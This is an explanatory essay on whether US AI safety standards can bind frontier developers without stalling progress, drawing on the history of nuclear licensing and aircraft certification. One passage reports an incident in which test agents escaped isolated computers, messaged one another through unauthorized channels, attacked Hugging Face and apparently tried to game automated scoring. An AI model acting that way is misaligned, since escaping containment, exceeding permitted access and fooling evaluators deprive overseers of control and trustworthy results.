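# Can national AI safety standards bind frontier developers without stalling development?

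## What it means for a safety standard to bind, and to stall development

A safety standard is a stated requirement for a product, process or outcome that someone can use to judge whether a company complies. Governments have long written such standards for nuclear reactors, aircraft, drugs, car exhaust and offshore oil platforms. They are now deciding whether to write them for the most capable artificial intelligence models, how strict to make them, and who should check compliance. Some critics fear the rules will be too weak to change what AI companies do, while others fear that rules strong enough to do so would halt development.

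In December 2026 the matter is wide open in the United States, where many of the leading companies have their headquarters. Congress has passed no law on these models, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a Congress without a consensus on what such a law should contain. Some company heads want common rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for slower progress and shared safety standards in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed about the slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

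President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on November 19, "We oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The adjective is uncertain. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would aim the remark at international rules and leave more room for an American one. In both versions, Trump also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

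Voters seem to lean the other way. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The new majorities, 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

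### Frontier developers and the harms at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these companies by their revenue and the amount of computation they use in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such firms, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. With so few firms, a regulator could keep staff at every one.

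Lawmakers have large harms in mind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave as examples a model that lets a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, one that can mount catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control through deception. It added that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have such abilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that the cyber risk was now real, citing his own company's Claude Mythos Preview model. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

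An incident in July 2026 illustrates the last of these fears. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing several models on very hard hacking exercises, using computers it had meant to isolate from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the models got around the isolation, passed messages to one another through unauthorized channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) on an improvised message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the groups' explanation was that the agents were mainly trying to learn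 how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack peaked.

Nobody was hurt in the incident, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same disposition, which he thinks could arrive within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident alone cannot confirm that forecast, but it does show that a developer can lose track of what its models are doing for days at a time.

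### Kinds of standard

A design standard prescribes a particular technique or component. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, comes close to one. According to WLRN, the bill would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a means of suspending them or shutting them down. It is not purely a design standard, because the company would choose how to build the switch. Inspectors like design standards because they only have to check whether the part is there. But a part can be present and still fail, and a shutdown mechanism might well fail against a system that is good at getting around controls.

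A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. OpenAI has sketched one in which developers would track each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, which OpenAI regards as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. At a set level of ability, known as a capability threshold, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further. For the first threshold, that would mostly mean showing that people can still monitor the model. Such a standard can be no more reliable than its measurements, and OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. Legislators can also write a technology-forcing standard, which requires a result that existing technology cannot deliver and sets a deadline for achieving it.

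A management-based standard requires a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, centered on such a requirement. Developers would have submitted plans to test for and mitigate "critical harms", which Ball and Ramakrishnan summarize as outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The approach suits a regulator that knows less about the technology than the company does. It also lets the company decide, at least in the first draft, how strict its plan will be.

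Governments can enforce any of these before a model's release or after something goes wrong. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under liability, developers choose when to release a model but pay if it causes harm. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. One statute can use both approaches. The SAFE draft would also let the government block a release, and a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) paired a legal duty of care with a power to block.

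Approval delays every model, even harmless ones, and requires someone to recognize the danger in advance. Liability involves no waiting period and leaves the judgment to the company, which usually knows most. But it works only through the prospect of paying damages, and no company can pay more than it is worth. For ordinary harms, liability looks like the less burdensome tool. For an engineered epidemic, or the sort of damage Amodei describes, the prospect of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent, so the case for approval is stronger.

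### What binding requires

A standard binds when it changes what a developer does and the developer cannot escape it by reinterpreting it, paying the fine or moving elsewhere. A legally mandatory rule can still fail any one of these tests.

Whether a rule changes conduct depends on its stringency, meaning how far it requires a developer to go beyond what it would have done anyway, which varies between firms. For example, Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. A law requiring them would demand little new from Anthropic but much more from a competitor that doesn't admit outside assessors. The law would still make a difference to Anthropic later, because the company could no longer end the practice by withdrawing its commitment.

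Developers might also comply with a standard on paper without reducing risk. Amodei explains that Anthropic at first favored only transparency rules because a law written too early might produce pointless paperwork while missing the real sources of risk. Developers could also avoid a standard by exploiting its definitions. Many proposals apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, which SB 1047 set at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that lawyers could argue about whether to count the computation that generates artificial training data, or how to count a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. Developers would have a reason to settle such questions so that their models fall just under the threshold. Some capable models might fall under it without any such effort. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier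 models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore define coverage by features of the company that are harder to shrink, such as its total spending on AI research.

Suppose the fine for skipping a required test is $10 million and the regulator catches half of all violations. The expected penalty is $5 million, so a developer that would lose more than that by waiting for the test has a financial reason to skip it. Waiting is expensive for frontier developers. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and speaks of "a real competitive cost". To deter firms that spend billions on a system, a fine has to be very large or detection close to certain. An order that blocks the model is harder to get around because the developer can't pay to lift it.

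Leaving a jurisdiction to avoid its rules is mostly a problem for state law. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that inconsistent state requirements might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Residents would then lose the service, and the model would not change. Under a federal standard, developers could no longer avoid the rules by leaving a state, only by leaving the country.

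### Delay, a slower rate and a stall

A safety standard causes a delay if it postpones a particular model, and a slowdown if it lengthens the time between models for as long as the standard is in force. It causes a stall if it stops development or nearly stops it.

A review stalls development only if it never ends or nobody can pass it. Otherwise, it delays releases or slows their rate, depending on whether the developer may train its next model during the review. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and each model takes two months to review. If the company can train the next model during the review, every release comes two months late, but there are still two a year. If it has to wait for clearance before training again, the cycle grows to eight months and output falls by a quarter, from four models every two years to three.

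A rule's effect also depends on whether it governs release or development. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule that required approval only before public release would not have applied to it. Extending the rule to training and internal testing would cover such models, but it would also make a real slowdown much more likely, because those activities produce the next model.

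Some advocates intend standards to slow development. Amodei wants companies to take the time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, though he says this pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, the legal power to make companies keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Slower growth should not count as a failure of such a rule unless companies used the extra time for something other than safety.

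### The main positions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes enforceable standards modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He would confine this power to those four areas and add protections against political favoritism. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, the company that takes more care falls behind commercially. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit the companies under them.

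The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading companies signed an accord under which firms will "self-police" through internal and external reviews, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The best argument for relying on auditors is that the government lacks technical expertise, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also note. That argument is compatible with making audits mandatory, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports for all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough.

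Opponents of new rules argue that they would make the United States lose its lead. Trump said in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* that if America does not have the technology, China will, and that this would be an "unbelievable disadvantage". In September he had said that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). By November he had softened his position, saying he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position". This objection depends on the length of the delay, so it might not rule out a standard that slowed development by a few weeks.

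The most restrictive position is that no standard is enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define, in the summary WLRN quotes, partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A court might have trouble deciding how much of today's frontier that covers. The argument for this position is that a standard assumes a developer can meet it and carry on, but if nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, an inspector has nothing to certify. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' course to Russian roulette. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. OpenAI intends to keep building but now accepts part of the premise,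 and proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, even if it is perfectly aligned.

### Three questions for every case

Much of this disagreement is about what rules do in practice, and older industries have decades of experience with that. We can compare a reactor license or an exhaust limit with the AI rules of the EU, California or the US federal government by asking three questions. How did the authorities set the required level of safety, and did anyone know at the time how to reach it? Who checked compliance, how much access did they have, and what could they do when they found a breach? And how did the rule affect the pace of development, as far as anyone can separate its effect from other influences on the industry?

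## Nuclear power licensing in the United States

In 1974 the United States had 54 working nuclear reactors and another 197 on order. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, predicted that nuclear plants would supply half of the country's electricity by the end of the century. According to Davis's *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (2011), utilities completed fewer than half of the reactors on order, and no one filed a new application for almost three decades, until 2007. In 2010 nuclear plants supplied 20% of the country's electricity.

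People cite US nuclear licensing more than any other case when they argue that safety rules can stall an industry. Construction certainly stalled, but it is harder to tell how much the rules contributed, because electricity demand and interest rates shifted in the same years and many of the projects were badly run.

### From design rules to numerical goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety and left the commission to decide what that meant. At first nobody could calculate the probability of a reactor accident, so the commission's engineers imagined particular severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required equipment that could cope with it. They also wanted several independent layers of protection, including an airtight building around the reactor, in case one layer failed. According to the NRC's *Development of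 Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), regulators in this period never directly asked how safe was safe enough, and they did not quantify the risk that remained.

For radiation doses, regulators adopted a different principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. An operator must keep reducing doses below the legal limit for as long as the reduction is worth its cost. The principle has no fixed stopping point, so in 1980 an advisory committee proposed that a plant spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the older commission, dropped ALARA from its draft safety goals in 1983 but kept it in its radiation rules.

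The NRC was drafting those goals because of an accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission urged the agency to spell out its safety philosophy. The policy that followed in 1986 set two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
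- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill one American in 2,000 each year, the first goal allows a reactor to add one death a year for every two million people living that close to it.

Whether a plant meets these goals depends partly on how many people live nearby and how radiation would spread, so the NRC also wanted a measure of the reactor alone. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark that a reactor should suffer core damage, meaning serious overheating of the fuel, less than once in 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one core damage accident a century. For new designs, the NRC also accepted an objective that the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents.

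None of these numbers was binding. The NRC told its staff to use them to judge whether the regulations as a whole were adequate, not as licensing requirements. A utility still had to comply with the detailed rules to get a license. The goals also came more than a decade after orders collapsed, so they can't have caused the stall.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. A federal study introduced the method for commercial reactors in 1975. Engineers start with something going wrong, list the safety systems that would have to fail before it became an accident, and multiply the probabilities.

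| Event | Chance, given the events above | Frequency of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 1 in 20 per year | once in 20 years |
| The backup diesel generators fail | 1 in 100 | once in 2,000 years |
| A steam-driven cooling pump also fails, and the core is damaged | 1 in 10 | once in 20,000 years |
| The containment building fails | 1 in 10 | once in 200,000 years |

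This chain alone reaches half the benchmark for core damage. A full assessment adds up every chain the engineers can think of, so two more like this one would put the plant over the benchmark.

The multiplication is only as accurate as the estimate of how failures are connected. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood both cuts off the grid and disables the generators. The generators are then certain to fail, instead of having a 1-in-100 chance of failing, and the flood alone leads to core damage once in 10,000 years, which is the entire allowance. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power, and three reactors partly melted down.

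The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 draft goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A similar gap would matter a great deal for AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main fears. The NRC's advisory committee also warned that the methods for calculating risk mostly described a plant's design and captured little about how well people ran it.

Some of the numbers also conflicted. The 1986 policy suggested that a large release of radiation should happen less than once in a million years of operation. But a reactor that just met the later benchmarks for core damage and containment would have one every 100,000 years on average. The staff spent years trying to define a "large release", concluded that the guideline was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and gave up in 1993.

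### Permits, inspectors and changing requirements

A utility needed a construction permit to start building a nuclear plant and a separate operating license to run it. It could therefore spend a decade and a large amount of money before learning whether it could sell any electricity. In 1989, New York's governor and the utility closed the Shoreham plant on Long Island over doubts about evacuating nearby residents. The plant was complete and connected to the grid but had never sold any electricity.

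Checks during construction also became more intrusive. In the late 1970s the NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants, a government version of the embedded evaluators that some people now want inside AI companies. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) describes how the NRC's quality standards became specific enough to cover pouring concrete and testing reinforcing bars, and how companies had to document far more of their work.

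Meanwhile, the requirements kept changing. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites a count of the regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied the new guidance to half-built plants, and crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. In 1971, a court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland made reactor licensing subject to a new environmental law, which affected 88 reactors at various stages. Licensing stopped for two years while the agency rewrote its rules. It paused again after Three Mile Island, when the NRC issued hundreds of new requirements, including some on fire protection and backup cooling.

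The scrutiny seems to have made plants somewhat safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American reactors, found that a 10% longer review for an operating license was associated with about 4% fewer reportable safety events once the plant was running. The result held up under many controls, but it is still a correlation. Reviewers probably spent longer on weaker applications, which would hide some of the benefit. But newer plants tended to face longer reviews and may have been better designed to begin with, which would exaggerate it.

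### What happened to costs and construction times

Reactors ordered in the 1950s took about 5 years to build on average, and those ordered in the 1970s took 14. Costs also rose. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covered 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. The earliest cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars and including financing, while those begun some eight years later cost about $3,100. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more land, labor, materials and equipment in each plant, and the rest came from financing and rising prices during construction.

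The best-known estimate of the effect of Three Mile Island comes from a 2016 cost history of 349 reactors in seven countries by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. They compared American reactors completed before the accident with those under construction when it happened and finished later. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, so longer borrowing alone can't explain the difference. Nordhaus, who argues for regulatory reform, adds in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that after the earlier Calvert Cliffs ruling, reactors took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more.

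A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the 1979 accident from those of other changes around that time. Utilities built the later plants during a period of high inflation and weak demand, when some owners had their own reasons to build slowly. The new rules also did not affect every plant equally. St. Lucie-2 in Florida was under construction at the time of the accident, yet its owner built it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* calls relatively competitive for a large power plant.

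To identify the causes of rising costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts. They found that 72% of the growth between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Pielke links this growth largely to regulation. That may be partly right, but the accounts show only that utilities paid for more engineers, not why they needed them. The underlying database attributes the growth to the spread of safety rules, along with rework, rushed engineering and low morale.

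For one structure, the containment building, the researchers also broke down cost growth by cause, attributing about 30% to safety staff and procedures interrupting work on site, another 30% to redesign, and most of the rest to crews becoming less productive for other reasons. The building's direct costs made up only 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, but advocates on both sides quote the first 30% as if it applied to whole plants. That figure leaves out any redesign done for safety, so it is better read as a minimum for this building.

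### Rival explanations

Orders for reactors fell sharply after 1974, five years before Three Mile Island. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) points out that 40% of American cancellations also came before the accident. Utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that demand for electricity would keep growing strongly. When it didn't, they had less use for the plants, however quickly regulators might have approved them. This timing rules out the popular account that a healthy industry collapsed because of the accident and the reaction to it. Regulation may still have contributed to the decline, because Calvert Cliffs and most of the new guides also came before 1979.

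Interest rates mattered mainly because construction took so long. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of construction grows to a debt of $1.61 after five years and $3.14 after twelve. A rule that adds years to construction therefore costs much more when interest rates are high. For much of the 1970s borrowing was cheap, since inflation often exceeded the interest on construction loans. Real interest rates rose after 1981, which raised the cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s. Those plants also had the longest delays.

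There is strong evidence that poor management raised costs and caused delays. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction had lower costs and improved with experience, while others did not show the same improvement. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews in which craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. Poor management also causes some delays that appear to be regulatory. At Olkiluoto in Finland, where construction began in 2005, safety inspectors held up the project after finding that the concrete in the foundation was too porous. That delay might be counted as regulatory, although the builders had made the faulty foundation.

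Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four designs that Americans had built in the largest numbers. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Many people blame the lack of standard designs, because American utilities bought from four competing vendors and customized their plants, which gave builders little chance to learn by repetition. But building the same reactor repeatedly did not help much when the rest of the plant, the site and the rules kept changing.

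For comparison, France and South Korea each had a single state-controlled utility that built the same designs in series. French costs still rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1970s to $2,300 in the 1990s. South Korea's fell from about $3,500 for its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, and then rose slightly. Lovering and her co-authors concluded from such cases that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive.

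Koomey and colleagues rejected that conclusion. They objected that overnight costs are misleading for projects that take a decade, and that the French data left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and other costs. With those and full interest included, they put the French total at €106 billion instead of €73 billion. They also objected that the figures for South Korea, the only country in the study where costs had clearly fallen in the modern era, came from the national utility without an independent audit. That objection still stands, but their complaint that the data were secret no longer does, because the Breakthrough Institute has put them online. If the South Korean figures are roughly right, cost escalation is avoidable, but South Korea had a single buyer, a single builder and a stable design, and we can't tell from one country which of those made the difference.

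### How much of the stall regulation explains

Regulation probably explains most of the increase in construction times. Davis reports that most studies reach that conclusion, and rework on half-built plants is an obvious mechanism. Regulation explains a smaller but still large share of the increase in costs, though no study has credibly estimated that share for whole plants. French costs more than doubled under a much more favorable system, which suggests that American costs would have risen considerably even with stable rules.

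Regulation played less of a role in the collapse in reactor orders and the long shortage that followed. In 2007 and 2008, when natural gas prices were at a record high and Congress seemed close to limiting carbon emissions, companies applied to build about two dozen reactors. Then gas prices fell, the climate bill failed, and most of the projects stalled, although the licensing rules had not become stricter. The head of one large nuclear company said he would not build until gas cost more than twice as much and carbon emissions were priced at $25 a ton.

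The most damaging feature of the American system was that requirements changed after utilities had committed their money. If a rule is strict but stable, a company can design for it once or decide not to build. AI developers are less exposed to such changes than utilities were, because training a model takes months, while building a nuclear plant could take a decade. They could still face a similar problem if a government changed its tests after training began but before the developer requested approval.

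There is also some evidence that the rules were stricter than the NRC's own goals required. By 1990 the agency had reviewed risk assessments for a sample of plants and found that the plants did better than its health goals. It said this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism".

### Reforms since 2024

Congress tried to make licensing cheaper with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which reduced some fees and created prizes for new reactor technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). Applicants still pay for most of the NRC's work on their cases.

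President Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a reactor license, as NBC Los Angeles reported in *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The order also required the agency to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

The NRC has finalized several parts of that program. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors that Congress set in motion in 2019. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants on this route propose their own measures of risk, and that probabilistic assessment becomes central to the safety case rather than a supplement, as it was under the older rules. Part 53 also drops the term ALARA. An October rule lets companies reuse test data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Energy and Defense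 Departments. Another rule, published on November 3, schedules contested licensing hearings to take 18 months in complex cases and 12 in simpler ones, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It covers only proceedings announced since December 3, so it has not had time to affect the pace of licensing.

Some of the changes reduce independent checking. One rule would limit the advisory committee that drafted the first numerical safety goals to legally required reviews and "novel or noteworthy" issues (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). It is due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws serious objections. The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that its most experienced people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing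 commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more positions. Deadlines can speed up needlessly slow reviews, but with too few qualified reviewers, the agency will have to either miss deadlines or review applications less closely.

Reviews can still take a long time. The NRC recently extended its review of a planned uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027. Most of the new rules also deal with the period before construction, while the costliest delays of the 1970s and 1980s came during construction. The agency can still order design changes to a partly built plant. Pielke would allow this only after a finding of substantial hazard, so that regulators could act on a serious discovery without subjecting builders to a steady flow of smaller revisions.

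## Certifying aircraft

Air travel boomed under strict safety rules, unlike nuclear construction, which stalled. Airlines worldwide carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has estimated that the risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. At the older rate, 4.5 billion boardings would mean almost 13,000 deaths a year.

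People who think strict rules and growth can go together often cite aviation, and in June 2026 Amodei chose it as his model for regulating frontier AI.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Under US rules, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems must be "extremely improbable". Catastrophic means that several people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets "extremely improbable" as about once in a billion flight hours. The number comes from British regulators, who were working out how to certify the supersonic Concorde in the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains their reasoning:

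1. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. To do no worse, a new aircraft's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the probability of every possible failure was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance.

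The result is 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives a second way to reach the number. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour then has a 1% chance of happening in the fleet's lifetime. But if there are 100 such possible failures, the expected number of accidents is one. "Extremely improbable" therefore describes each failure separately and is a much weaker guarantee about the aircraft as a whole.

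Modern fleets are also much larger. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. If those flights averaged two hours, the original allowance would permit about 12 catastrophic system failures. The FAA has kept its number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat the number as a target for the accident rate.

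This target was easier to justify than the NRC's goals for reactors, which regulators derived from the other risks in people's lives. The British based theirs on what aircraft were already achieving, so manufacturers had good reason to think they could meet the standard.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Before airlines can fly a new model, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA and the company first settle which rules apply, and the company proposes how it will show that it meets them. Its engineers then work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or malfunctioned, and classify the failures by severity. The severity determines how rare a failure must be and how thoroughly the company has to check any software involved.

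| Class of failure | Worst effect | Allowed frequency per flight hour | Software level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
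| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer can show that such a failure is very unlikely. Critical systems therefore need backups. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a backup has already failed without anyone noticing. The main system can then fail no more than once in a million hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion. As with reactors, a single event could disable both systems at once, so engineers have to separately study common causes such as a fire or a burst tire.

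Pilots can also serve as a backup. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so engineers may assume the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognizable and the response doesn't demand too much of them.

### Software assurance under DO-178C

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a valve breaks, but software fails when particular circumstances trigger a mistake in its design, not because it wears out. No practical amount of testing could show that such failures will happen less than once in a billion hours, so regulators accept evidence about how carefully a company developed the software.

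The main guidance is DO-178C, which a joint American and European committee completed in 2011. It sets objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documenting software. For example, the company has to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. The number of objectives has little to do with the failure rates in the table. Level A software supports functions whose failure must be 100 times rarer than at Level B, but it has only two more objectives. The larger difference is that someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of the objectives at Level A, compared with 18 at Level B.

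It is not obvious why more checking should justify relying on a lower failure rate. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the checking raises confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let *p* be the probability that it has none, and *q* the probability that faulty software will fail on any given flight. The chance of completing *n* flights without a failure is then:

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

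If good development practices justify a 99% probability *p* that the software has no faults, the chance of never having a failure is at least 99%, however many flights there are. The second term covers the case where the software has a fault. If faulty software has a 1 in 10,000 chance *q* of failing on each flight, it has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure but almost no chance of completing 100,000.

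Flight tests might provide only 1,000 flights' worth of evidence, while a successful model could make a billion flights over its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues argued that regulators initially need only enough evidence for the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are in service. If those months go well, the experience supports a larger fleet for the next six. They offered this as a hypothesis about why certification works and proposed experiments to test it. Nobody had established the right value of *p*.

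Certified aircraft software had an excellent record as of 2014. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), which covers the previous edition of the guidance, found that no one had attributed the loss of a jet in passenger service to software failure, although there were over 22,000 certified jets worldwide. It also found no public evidence of how many defects Level A software contains, or whether the higher levels do any better than the lower ones. Rushby thinks the guidance is sound but that the industry's experience, conservatism and safety culture may deserve some of the credit.

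Meeting DO-178C's objectives also does not, by itself, make software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's unstated argument that software meeting the standard's objectives is safe in *Explicate ’78*. They found that the argument depends on a separate safety assessment and on correct requirements for the whole system. If those requirements are wrong, software can meet all 71 objectives and still cause a crash.

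### Checking by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has never employed enough engineers to do all this checking, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees whom it authorizes. Boeing has a unit of these employees under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Although they work for Boeing, they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

Rushby acknowledged that delegation might look like a conflict of interest, but noted that insiders may know a system better than any outside reviewer and that delegation puts many more people to work on oversight. An embedded evaluator at an AI company would have similar access but would not work for the company, and who employed the reviewers turned out to matter for the Boeing 737 MAX.

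### The 737 MAX

The MAX updated a design the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS could activate on a single sensor's reading, so one faulty sensor could send the aircraft toward the ground.

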